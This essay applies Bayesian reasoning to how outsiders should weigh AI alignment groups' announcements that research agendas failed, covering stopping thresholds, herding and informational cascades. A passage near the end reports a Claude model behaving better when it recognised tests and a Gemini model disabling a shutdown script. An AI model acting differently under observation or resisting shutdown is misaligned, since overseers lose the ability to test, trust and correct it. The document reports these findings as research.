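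A MIRI employee pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised some of the researchers whose work Shimi admired. MIRI employed one of them and was paying another. Shimi later apologised for his tone, which he called needlessly aggressive and uncharitable, and asked readers to treat his harshest claims as impressions. He still thought the underlying issues mattered.

Another participant made the same complaint more calmly. They argued that someone who concludes from theory alone that exercise could never make them stronger would do well to go to the gym for a month and see. Likewise, MIRI's leaders could spend an hour a month working on the standard problems of prosaic alignment and publish the results, including the failures. The suggestion is sensible because a group that has not seriously tried a method has no private record of failure to report, and outsiders can judge its pessimism by its public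 arguments alone.

Bourgon's update drew similar objections in 2024. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter did not think so few attempts were overwhelming evidence that the situation was hopeless. A field can appear stuck when its concepts are wrong and then move quickly, as happened with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, because they assumed that something in the universe must be absolutely at rest.

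The estimate of 10 to 20 is a guess, but the commenter is right to give less weight to attempts that share assumptions. The historical examples are weaker evidence because they are all successes, and there are many problems that clever people did not solve when they needed to. The examples show that sudden progress is possible, which doesn't contradict Bourgon's claim that it was very unlikely to come soon enough.

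Wei Dai, another critic, had argued in 2011 that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. As he remembered it, MIRI disagreed mainly because it was confident it could quickly solve both AI and alignment itself. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky had come to support something like his plan, but he thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. He doubted anyone could be so certain this far in advance. He also worried that if alignment appeared to advance over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, people might stop listening to MIRI about every other danger.

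One earlier mistake is too little evidence to tell whether an organisation that was once too hopeful and is now very gloomy has learned its lesson or overcorrected. Wei Dai's estimates are more useful to an outsider. He estimated about a 50% chance that a failure of alignment would cost humanity most of its future, and about the same chance of losing it in some other way even if alignment succeeded. He considered this more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development. So a funder could support MIRI's policy work without accepting its opinion of alignment research.

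A MIRI employee answered that MIRI should say what it believed and lose credibility if its predictions turned out wrong. The employee added that Soares was less pessimistic about the technical problem than people assumed, and that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. An official update written as "we" can hide a good deal of disagreement among staff.

In a passage the employee quoted, Soares described alignment as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", of a kind that humanity has solved many times. The main complication, he thought, was that people would probably have to master it before they had spent much time working with generally intelligent machines. He called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he found alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He had lost hope because nobody seemed to be working on the hard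 parts, and he did not expect most researchers to see the need until it was too late. Yudkowsky, who was more pessimistic, no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because its institutions could not tell real progress from bogus progress.

If Soares is right, the obstacle is what other researchers choose to work on, not that the problem is too hard, so someone who already works on the parts he considers hard has little reason to be discouraged. His explanation puts most of the blame on other people, which is a reason for some caution. But outsiders can check it far more easily than they could check MIRI's secret experiments, by reading what other groups publish and seeing whether it deals with the difficulties that Soares says everyone is avoiding.

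## Calculating how far to change an estimate

An outsider who has formed a view of the pressures on a group can use Bayes' rule to decide how far the group's verdict should change an estimate. The probabilities in the following model are illustrative, not ratings of a real agenda. They show how the calculation works and which inputs matter most.

Suppose an outsider gives a research direction a 30% chance of being tractable. A group has worked on it for some years and must now either announce failure or carry on. The outsider thinks the group would announce failure with probability 0.8 if the direction were intractable and 0.3 if it were tractable. In 100 such cases, 56 of the 70 groups on intractable directions would announce failure, as would 9 of the 30 groups on tractable ones. Since 9 of these 65 announcements concern a tractable direction, the outsider's estimate should fall from 30%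 to about 14% if the group announces failure.

The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), a review of how statisticians measure the strength of evidence, describes a ratio between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", one of 3 to 20 as positive evidence, and one of 20 to 150 as strong. These are only rough labels, and here evidence from the lowest class has more than halved the outsider's estimate.

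The outsider should also change their estimate if the group carries on. Of the 35 groups that do, 21 (60%) are working on tractable directions. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* gives the general rule that people should expect new information to leave their estimates unchanged on average. Here the chance of a verdict is 65%, and 65% of 13.8% plus 35% of 60% equals the original 30%. Someone who would drop to 14% after a verdict but stay at 30% if the group carried on is making a mistake, because their estimate can only go down. If 60% seems far too high for a group that has merely kept going, at least one of the outsider's original probabilities is probably wrong.

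### How the stopping threshold changes the result

The same announcement from a different group can have a very different effect. A group reluctant to stop might announce failure with probability 0.4 if the direction is intractable and 0.05 if it is tractable. For a group ready to stop, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.7.

| Group | Chance of a verdict if intractable | Chance of a verdict if tractable | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a verdict | Estimate if the group carries on |
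|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 14% | 60% |
| Reluctant to stop | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 5% | 40% |
| Ready to stop | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24% | 72% |

The reluctant group misses more than half of the intractable directions, but its verdict that a direction is intractable is stronger evidence than the same verdict from either of the other two groups. This is because it rarely gives up on a direction that would have worked, which raises the likelihood ratio. The ready group provides more useful evidence when it continues, because it would probably have stopped if it had seen anything discouraging.

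Doctors face the same trade-off when they choose a cut-off for a blood test. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) works through a hypothetical diabetes test that measures fasting blood sugar. With a cut-off of 98 milligrams per decilitre, 60% of people with diabetes test positive and so do 5% of healthy people, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. A positive result then raises a person's chance of having diabetes from 10% to 57%. With a cut-off of 93, the test catches 81% of people with diabetes, but 23% of healthy people also test positive. The ratio falls to about 3.5, and a positive result raises the same person's chance from 10% to only 28%.

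People whose blood sugar lies between 93 and 98 test positive only at the lower cut-off, and for them the ratio is just 1.17. A doctor who sees the reading can therefore make a better estimate than one who is told only that the test was positive. For the same reason, an outsider who can examine a group's results has less need to guess its threshold. DeepMind's team published enough for outsiders to judge much of the evidence directly, while MIRI gave them little more than its conclusion.

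### Stopping for unrelated reasons

A group can also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with its research. Its main funder might close, for instance, or its leader might fall ill. Let q be the probability that the group would have stopped and announced failure anyway. If p is the chance of a verdict on the research alone, the total chance becomes

q + (1 − q)p

With q = 0.5, the typical group's probabilities rise from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.65. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4, so the outsider's estimate ends at about 24% instead of 14%.

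The result is the same for the group that is ready to stop, but the two cases differ if the group continues. A ready group that continues has probably seen encouraging results, so the estimate rises to 72%. A typical group that continues has also avoided an unrelated misfortune, but that is no evidence about the research, so the estimate is 60% whatever the value of q.

Unrelated reasons for stopping most weaken the verdicts that would otherwise be the strongest evidence. If q is only 0.1, the reluctant group's ratio falls from 8 to about 3.2, and the outsider's estimate after a verdict is 12% instead of 5%. The reluctant group so rarely gives up on a tractable direction that even a small chance of an outside cause accounts for most of its mistaken announcements. Before giving a reluctant group's verdict extra weight, an outsider should find out whether something else forced the group to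 stop.

The outsider can estimate what share of such announcements have unrelated causes, rather than guess q. An unrelated announcement leaves the estimate at 30% and a typical research-based one lowers it to 14%, so the new estimate is the average of these two figures, weighted by that share. When q is 0.5, about 61% of the typical group's announcements have unrelated causes, which gives 24% again.

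Clinical trials suggest that this share can be very large. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues sorted stopped trials by reason and found that few had ended because of efficacy or safety. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* lists low recruitment as the reason given for 43.0% of 2,202 trials that ended early, and futility for only 8.4%. If 90% of verdicts on research agendas had unrelated causes, the outsider's estimate would fall only from 30% to 28%.

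The true share is probably much lower for verdicts, because a group that says its agenda failed is claiming more than that it stopped. But stated reasons can mislead in both directions. About 8% of the cardiovascular trials reported as stopped for low recruitment had enrolled at least 80% of their planned patients. Genetic evidence offers a partial check. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the odds of genetic support were 39% lower for trials that stopped because of negative results. Trials halted by COVID-19 showed no such link, which is consistent with the model's likelihood ratio of about one for unrelated stops.

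### When nobody knows which way the bias runs

An outsider may suspect that a group is biased without knowing whether it was reluctant or ready to stop. Suppose the two are equally likely. It is tempting to average their likelihood ratios, 8 and 1.4, which gives 4.7 and lowers the estimate to about 8%. This is wrong. The outsider should average the probabilities first:

chance of a verdict if intractable = (0.4 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675

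chance of a verdict if tractable = (0.05 + 0.7)/2 = 0.375

The ratio of these is 1.8, and the estimate falls only to about 19%. It falls no further because three quarters of the failure announcements an outsider hears come from ready groups, which in this example announce failure about 88% of the time, compared with about 30% for reluctant groups. Kass and Raftery give the general method, which is to average over whatever is unknown within each hypothesis before taking the ratio.

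A verdict can also change how much an outsider trusts the group. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models for judging a claim and its source together. In the simpler one, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed, a source either is perfectly reliable or answers as if by tossing a coin. Suppose two outsiders each give a group a 50% chance of being reliable, and the group then announces that a direction is intractable. The first outsider, who already gave intractability a 70% chance, raises that to about 88% and their trust in the group to 58%. The second, who gave it only a 10% chance, raises that to 25%, but their trust in the group falls to 17%. Because they now trust the group to different degrees, they will also react differently to its later announcements.

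Each of them reasons correctly from their starting point, but both use the claim and its source to judge each other. Merdes and colleagues argue that neither model solves this problem. An outsider can still reduce it by writing down how far they trust the group before hearing its verdict, based on evidence such as the accuracy of its past forecasts.

### Removing the group's own prior

When a group says how likely it thinks success is, an outsider who adopts its number also adopts the group's initial optimism or pessimism. A better method is to work out how far the group's estimate has moved and apply the same change to one's own.

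Christiano, for example, put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Suppose that after another year of work he lowered this to 2%. His odds would have fallen from 1:9 to 1:49, a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. An outsider who had started at 40%, or odds of 2:3, should divide those odds by 5.4, which gives a probability of about 11%. Copying the 2% would mean adopting Christiano's lower starting estimate as well as his evidence.

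This works because, as Kass and Raftery explain, the ratio of posterior odds to prior odds does not depend on the prior, so it measures only the evidence. Forensic experts use the same principle. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* advises pathologists and anthropologists to state only the likelihood ratio for their own findings, since the prior odds depend on all the other information in a case and are outside their expertise.

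Forensic scientists disagree about how far one person can rely on another's likelihood ratio. The statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer argued that Bayesian decision theory covers only personal decisions and does not support passing a likelihood ratio from an expert to a separate decision maker. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) criticised that argument in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Lund and Iyer's objection has some force for research agendas, because the factor of 5.4 would be Christiano's reading of ARC's results. Matolcsi, who also knew the work from inside, might have read the same results quite differently.

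The calculation can also go wrong if the outsider's 40% already takes account of disappointing results that ARC published during the year, because dividing the odds by the full 5.4 then counts those results twice. If the published results had already lowered the odds by a factor of 2, the outsider should divide only by the remaining 2.7, which gives about 20%.

A group's prior may also contain private information. If a group began at 10% because its members had secretly tried a similar idea and failed, an outsider who removes that prior discards good evidence. Removing a low prior makes most sense when it reflects a general outlook that the outsider does not share.

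Outsiders should also ask what a group means by a very low number. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi admitted he was nervous about giving the ambitious plan a probability of about 0%, since it might sound overconfident. But he said that if he raised the number just to avoid sounding overconfident, the stakes were so high that he would have to work at ARC, so he kept to his own reading of the arguments. That is an understandable way to make a decision, but the resulting estimate is hard to use in a calculation. Suppose he had started at 15%, within the range his colleagues usually gave. Both 1% and 0.1% round to "about zero", but a fall to 1% would cut the odds by a factor of about 17, and a fall to 0.1% by a factor of about 176.

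### Why a pessimist's verdict is weaker

A group with low initial hopes needs little evidence to reach its stopping threshold. A group that starts at a 10% chance of success will fall to 5% on evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.1, while a group that starts at 40% needs a factor of about 12.7. If both groups announce that they now see a 5% chance of success, an outsider who began at 30% should fall to about 17% on the first group's evidence and to about 3% on the second's.

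These factors also limit how often each group can give up by mistake. Suppose both groups interpret their evidence correctly, stop as soon as they reach 5%, and eventually give up on every intractable direction. The pessimistic group would then also give up on about 47% of the tractable directions (1 divided by 2.1), and the optimistic group on about 8%. So the pessimistic group resembles the one in the table that was ready to stop, even though it handles evidence without bias.

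An outsider should therefore correct for pessimism only once, because correcting twice would make the group's verdict look weaker than it is. If the group has published its estimates from before and after the work, the outsider can use the change between them. If not, the outsider can raise their estimate of the chance that the group would have announced failure even if the direction were tractable.

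### Dividing the blame

The model so far has only two possibilities, but an outsider can extend it to include all three possible reasons Soares named for MIRI's failure: his team's execution, the difficulty of the domain and flaws in the theory. Suppose that before a project begins, the outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that the domain is intractable, a 30% chance that the domain is tractable but the group's theory is flawed, and a 30% chance that the domain is tractable and the theory is sound. In that last case, the project can still fail through poor execution or bad luck.

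| Possibility | Before | Chance of failure | Before × chance of failure | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain intractable | 40% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 48% |
| Domain tractable, theory flawed | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 34% |
| Both sound | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 19% |

The three products add up to 0.80. Dividing each by this total gives the last column, which adds up to 101% because of rounding. The chance that the group's approach is sound falls by more than a third, from 30% to 19%. The chance that the domain is tractable falls much less, from 60% to about 53%, because a flawed theory explains the failure nearly as well as an intractable domain does. The failure is therefore much worse news for someone using the same theory than for someone working on the problem in another way.

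The size of the update also depends on the team's skill. If a skilled team would fail only 10% of the time with a sound theory in a tractable domain, its failure would raise the probability that the domain is intractable from 40% to 56% and leave only a 4% chance that the theory is sound and the domain tractable. If a disorganised team would fail 90% of the time under the same conditions, its failure would hardly change these probabilities.

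The failure is poor evidence for choosing between a flawed theory and an intractable domain, because both made it likely. The outsider needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a different approach to the same problem later partly succeeds, and the outsider thinks this had a 5% chance of happening in an intractable domain and a 30% chance in a tractable one. The probability that the domain is intractable then drops from 48% to 13%, and a flawed theory becomes the most likely explanation, at 56%.

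When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied Bayes' rule to a case from astronomy. The moon appeared to be slowly speeding up. Laplace had seemed to explain this with Newton's theory, but in the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the supporting assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

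Dorling supposed that an astronomer had given Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the assumption 60%. After the failed prediction, the theory falls only to 89.7%, while the assumption falls to 0.3%. The theory remains probable because almost none of its serious rivals could explain the moon's motion either. Dorling estimated that rivals able to explain it accounted for about 2% of the probability an astronomer would have given to all rivals combined. The theory's higher starting probability is only part of the reason, since even if the assumption had started at 99%, it would have fallen to about 17% and the theory only to 75%.

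A failed alignment agenda is usually in a weaker position than Newton's theory was, because it has no long record of successful predictions and anyone who doubted its theory expected it to fail. Its supporters can't assume that the theory will be cleared of blame, as Newton's was.

Researchers may still have good reason to keep a theory after a failure. Gershman (2019) argues that people who resist evidence against a theory can be updating rationally, and gives the example of Neptune, which was discovered after astronomers explained the odd motion of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Some of MIRI's staff likewise tried to rescue the 2017 research by looking for mistakes in how they had carried it out. If one of them had started with a 70% chance that both the theory and the domain were sound, a 20% chance that the domain was intractable and a 10% chance that the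 theory was flawed, the same failure would leave them at 56% for both being sound. Trying to rescue the research could therefore have been reasonable, even if an outsider who started with the first set of numbers was right to look elsewhere.

### Where the inputs could come from

The more important of the two verdict probabilities is the chance that the group would have announced failure if the direction were tractable. Lowering it from the original example's 0.3 to 0.1 changes the outsider's final estimate from 14% to 5%, and raising it to 0.5 changes the estimate to 21%. The chance of the same verdict if the direction is intractable matters less, since any value between 0.6 and 0.95 gives an estimate between 18% and 12%. The outsider's prior matters at least as much as either probability. With the original verdict probabilities, someone who starts at 10% ends at 4%, and someone who starts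 at 60% ends at 36%.

The more important verdict probability is also hard to observe, because people seldom find out which abandoned directions would have worked. Research on newspapers suggests one way to estimate a threshold indirectly. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) studied endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In their model, a newspaper privately learns something about the candidates and endorses the Democrat if the evidence in the Democrat's favour exceeds a threshold. Readers see only the endorsement. They estimated each newspaper's threshold from its owner and from its readers' preferences before the endorsement, then used surveys to see how readers responded.

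The researchers estimate that the *New York Times* was 90% likely to endorse the Democrat in 2000, and that its endorsement of Al Gore persuaded fewer than 1% of its readers to switch. Surprising endorsements by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* persuaded about 3%. Readers seem to have allowed for bias roughly as they should under the model, although the evidence was weaker when the researchers included a separate trend for each newspaper.

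An outsider could estimate a research group's threshold in a similar way, from how it is funded and whether its staff have other work to turn to. A group's past decisions are harder to use. Knight and Chiang tried estimating newspapers' thresholds from their earlier endorsements, but had to exclude those that had always backed the same party, because the method could not estimate their thresholds. Most alignment groups have announced one failure or none, so the same problem applies to them.

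Groups could supply better inputs by saying in advance what they expect to achieve. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the person who had recently returned to ARC described its new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" and welcomed the chance to succeed or fail faster. If ARC's plan makes definite predictions that would probably come true in a tractable direction, ARC is less likely to announce failure by mistake, and a negative verdict would be stronger evidence.

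MIRI gave no probabilities in its 2020 announcement, but an outsider can still allow for the deadline that was part of its reason for stopping. Someone who expected artificial general intelligence to take much longer might count the direction as tractable if it could succeed on their own schedule, and so think MIRI quite likely to have given up on it even if it was tractable. If that raised the chance of a mistaken verdict from 0.3 to 0.6, their estimate that the direction is tractable would fall only from 30% to 24%.

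### The objection of false precision

A figure such as 14% combines three numbers the outsider made up, but it can look like a measurement. One remedy is to report a range. If the outsider's prior could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and the group could be any of the three in the first table, the estimate after a verdict could be anywhere from 3% to 33%. Kass and Raftery recommend checking how far a conclusion depends on its inputs, and Dorling insisted that a result should hold when the guesses behind it vary within reason. By that standard, the outsider has not established the 14%. The finding that failure counts more against the approach than against the domain is much safer, since it holds whenever a flawed theory would lead to failure about as often as an intractable domain would.

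A deeper objection is that people who disagreed about whether to blame the theory or the domain will also disagree about which probabilities to use in the calculation, and Bayes' rule cannot settle whose are better. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian way of dividing blame begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and proposes a different Bayesian method.

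The objection is right that the inputs need their own defence, but shifting the argument to them can be useful. Two funders who disagree about whether an agenda "really failed" may get stuck there. If they write down their inputs, they may find that they agree about the theory and differ only over how readily the group gives up, which they can investigate.

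## Telling independent verdicts from copied ones

Suppose three groups announce in turn that the same approach has failed. An outsider starts with even odds that the approach is intractable and gives each verdict a likelihood ratio of 2. If each group judged from its own work, the ratios multiply to 8, and the outsider should end up 89% confident that the approach is intractable. If the second and third groups merely repeated the first, only the first verdict counts, and the outsider should be 67% confident.

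Many real verdicts are partly independent and partly copied. Suppose a group judging alone would announce failure with probability 2/3 if the approach were intractable and 1/3 if it were tractable. After hearing another group announce failure, it copies that verdict half the time, regardless of its own evidence. Its chance of agreeing is then 5/6 if the approach is intractable and 2/3 if it is tractable, a ratio of 1.25, compared with 2 if it had judged alone.

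| How the second and third groups decided | Combined ratio of the three verdicts | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From their own work | 8 | 89% |
| By copying half the time | 3.1 | 76% |
| By copying every time | 2 | 67% |

Copying weakens a verdict, as an unrelated reason for stopping does, but it doesn't weaken a decision to carry on, which keeps its full ratio of 2 in favour of the approach. One independent verdict, one half-copied verdict and one decision to carry on therefore give 2 × 1.25 × 1/2 = 1.25 against the approach, or about 56%. An outsider who gave all three full weight would arrive at 67%.

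### Agreement, deference and herding

Herding means following other people's choices and thereby hiding one's own evidence, so later observers count one judgment several times. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes people doing what everyone else is doing even when their private information suggests something quite different.

From outside, herding can look like agreement between groups that examined separate evidence, which is one of the best reasons to believe a claim. Herding can also overlap with deference. Deference concerns what a team should believe, and a small team may be right to trust a larger one over its own results. Whether the team is herding depends on what other people can learn from its decision. If it explains that it stopped because DeepMind did, although its own experiments were going well, outsiders know not to count a second failure and can add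 the good experiments to their evidence. If it announces only that its agenda failed, the statement is true but misleads outsiders into counting a second failure.

People also copy to protect their reputations. Banerjee contrasts his model with an earlier one in which managers imitate each other because their employers reward them for seeming to be right. A researcher who fears looking naive for sticking with an unfashionable method has a similar motive.

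### How a cascade starts

Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one and B has a 49% chance. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. But the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels the first person's tip for A, so the second person relies on the 51% odds and goes to A too. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. All 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed their own tip and gone to B, the third would have gone to B too, and so would everyone else.

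*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently developed a similar model. An informational cascade begins when someone does best to follow the people ahead of them regardless of their own information. Suppose research groups decide one at a time whether to give up an approach, starting from even odds that it is intractable. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and each sees only what earlier groups did.

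1. The first group finds discouraging evidence and stops. Everyone can infer what it found, so the odds of intractability rise to 2 to 1.
2. The second group also stops if its evidence is discouraging. If its evidence is encouraging, the two findings cancel out, and in the model the group tosses a coin. Its decision to stop therefore has a ratio of only 1.25, like that of the group that copies half the time. The odds are now 2.5 to 1, or 71%.
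3. The third group has encouraging evidence, which halves the odds to 1.25 to 1. Intractability is still the better bet, at 56%, so the group stops. It would have stopped with discouraging evidence too.
4. The fourth group knows that the third group's decision revealed nothing. It is in the same position and does the same, as does every group after it.

After ten groups have stopped, the probability that the approach is intractable is still 71%. An outsider who treated their decisions as ten independent verdicts would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%.

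Each group acts sensibly, yet the whole crowd does hardly better than its first member. With evidence of this quality, there is a 78% chance that a cascade has begun after only two groups. By the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive, the eventual cascade is wrong 29% of the time, while a single group relying on its own evidence would be wrong 33% of the time.

The solution is to let later groups see the evidence as well as the decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when people can see earlier signals and not just earlier decisions, a long enough run of contrary signals changes everyone's behaviour. This is another reason to value DeepMind's detailed March 2025 report over MIRI's bare 2020 conclusion.

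Cascades are also fragile. If someone published one encouraging result with a ratio of 2 after the second group stopped, the odds would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. A third group with encouraging evidence of its own would then put the odds below even and continue its work.

These percentages are only a guide, because the model assumes that people make a single yes-or-no choice in turn, while people in real groups can wait, explain themselves or telephone each other. The model fits some situations better, such as one Bikhchandani and colleagues mention, in which a referee learns that two journals have already rejected a paper. A funder who hears that two others turned down an application is in much the same position.

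### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with students and two urns. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Each student drew a ball in private and guessed which urn it came from, and later students were told the guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible. Students often went against the ball they had drawn, as the model predicts.

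But people don't follow others as readily as they should. In 13 experiments of this kind that Georg Weizsäcker pooled in 2010, players went against their own signal less than half the time when doing so would have earned them more. On average, they abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although they would have earned more by doing so at any odds better than even.

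This stubbornness costs the players money, but it helps anyone watching them. In the example above, the odds against the third group's own evidence were only 1.25 to 1. The average player in Weizsäcker's data would have stuck with their own evidence at those odds, so the cascade would not have started there. A string of verdicts may therefore contain more independent judgment than the pure theory implies. The players' stubbornness also suggests that an outsider with some evidence of their own risks listening to others too little. However, the experiments are a limited guide to research because the players knew exactly how good everyone's evidence was.

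### Drug companies after a rival's failure

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured how companies respond when a competitor drops a project. He followed more than 10,600 projects, each a drug aimed at one disease, that entered phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014. When a rival abandoned a drug that acted on the same biological target, in the same way, against the same disease, the rate at which companies dropped their own projects rose by 109% over about the next two quarters. If the rival's drug used the same technology against a different disease, the rate rose by about 18%. A rival's failure with a different technology made no difference on average, even when it left the remaining companies with one competitor fewer.

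Krieger describes a case from 2018, when Incyte announced that a new kind of cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and said this was partly because of a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, citing emerging data on the same biological pathway. Someone who treated these as three independent failures would have counted one result three times, although NewLink and Bristol-Myers explained their decisions well enough for a careful reader to notice.

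Companies testing the same idea might also stop at about the same time because each discovers separately that it doesn't work. Krieger ran several checks to tell whether companies were instead learning from each other. He compared each project with others of the same age, in the same disease area, that had no recent news of a rival. He found no rise in exits during the three quarters before the rival's announcement. The pattern also held among young projects alone, some of them no more than six quarters into phase 2. The typical trial took over two years, so most of these companies could not yet have had final results. Leaving out projects close to the end of their own trials made little difference. A company may see worrying signs before its trial ends, so separate discoveries could still explain some exits, but they are unlikely to explain most of the jump.

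If news of a failure raises the exit rate by 109%, slightly more than half of the exits in that period would not have happened then without the news. This is a good reason to doubt that a second group reached its verdict independently when it gives up a nearly identical method within months of the first. But such close failures were rare. In Krieger's rough simulation, companies that could not learn from rivals would have abandoned only about 5% fewer projects overall.

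Companies with more evidence of their own were also less influenced by rivals' failures. Those with projects in phase 3 showed no response to rivals' failures in phase 2. In alignment, researchers who had only just begun to test the approach are probably the most likely to be repeating someone else's verdict.

Krieger estimates that learning from rivals redirected more than $2 billion of research spending, but he acknowledges that his estimates can't show whether the extra terminations were wise. That depends on how the abandoned drugs would have performed, and nobody finished testing them. The companies that stopped saved a lot of money if the technology was unsound, but they gave up good projects if the first drug failed because of some peculiarity of its own.

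### When a rival leaves the race

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) analyses a race between two firms for the same invention. Each firm starts with private information about how promising the project is, and then sees only whether its rival is still in the race. As long as the rival stays, each firm assumes that the rival's information is good enough to justify staying, so it stays longer too.

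When one firm quits, the other can work out from the date how discouraging the quitter's information was, and it suddenly becomes less hopeful. It may leave at once and regret not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the "survivor's curse". In the "quitter's curse", the survivor carries on and the quitter realises that it left too soon, because the survivor now knows what both of them knew and still thinks the project worthwhile.

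So two exits in quick succession are weaker evidence than two separate verdicts, but the second is still informative because the survivor combined both firms' information before deciding to stop. If the survivor stays, an outsider should take that decision seriously, because the survivor is better informed than either firm was before. In the model, two groups may also take courage from each other's persistence before anyone quits, even when neither has had an encouraging result.

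Moscarini and Squintani cite the "fifth-generation" computers of the 1980s as an example of several teams giving up the same research. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe all tried to build machines that did many calculations in parallel, and all had abandoned the effort by the early 1990s. The few machines they produced failed commercially, so the teams' common lack of success may explain the timing just as well as the survivor's curse does.

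The firms in the model compete for one prize and hide what they know, but alignment groups often publish their results and have less reason to hide a success. Among the main alignment cases, MIRI's 2020 announcement, which disclosed little, is closest to the model.

### DeepMind's call to other researchers

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It was disappointed by how little this ambitious work had achieved, both its own and other people's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommended that more researchers join it in starting from a concrete safety problem, picking a task that gives measurable feedback, and trying the simplest methods first.

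An outsider who already lowered their opinion of interpretability in March needs to know how much of this was new. The simplest way to find out is to list the pieces of evidence instead of the announcements.

| Evidence the team cited | Who produced it | New since March 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes built on sparse autoencoders coped worse than predicted with unfamiliar prompts | DeepMind | No |
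| Autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from models | Other groups | No |
| A very simple method stopped a model from recognising tests, and autoencoders did no better | Anthropic | Yes |
| Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown | DeepMind | Yes |

In the Anthropic example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests because it had become so good at telling when it was being tested. Researchers made it less aware of the test by subtracting the difference between its activations on two prompts, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the shutdown case, a Gemini model disabled a script that would have turned it off. Its reasoning showed that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority, and once the instructions made this clear, it always complied.

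These useful results show that simple methods can be enough for some important tasks, but they are much weaker evidence on whether complete reverse-engineering is possible. The team called the ambitious work "one bet among several" and said that it wasn't useless and that people shouldn't stop doing it. Its claim was about where one more researcher would do the most good. That depends on what other researchers are doing, so the advice might stop being good if nearly everyone followed it.

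Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has expressed much the same opinion several times. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he had already moved from hoping for full understanding to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many. The day after the December post appeared, he gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), in which he was much ruder about what the ambitious work had contributed to the Anthropic result but offered no further evidence. A newcomer who came across the March report, the interview, the post and the talk might still feel that the case against reverse-engineering was getting stronger each time.

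The team was unusually open about where its ideas came from. It thanked a colleague, Rohin Shah, for "being right about many of these points well before we were", and listed nine other people who had influenced it, including Sam Marks, who had questioned its reasoning in March, and Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on test awareness. If any of them says that interpretability should become more pragmatic, an outsider shouldn't count this as independent confirmation of DeepMind's opinion, which came partly from them. The experimental results depend less on these influences, because a probe gets the same score whoever persuaded the researchers to run it, but friends with similar views may choose similar experiments.

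### Replies and retrospectives

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter said he had doubted this kind of interpretability for years, had left it out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety for that reason, and thought the outcome entirely foreseeable. He can't have copied DeepMind, because he reached his verdict first. His forecast deserves credit, but repeating it in 2025 did not add a second piece of evidence.

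The same commenter blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship". If he was right, the enthusiasm was also copied. In that case, an outsider who thought highly of reverse-engineering because so many clever people were doing it should have started with a lower estimate, and has less reason to be shocked by the retreat.

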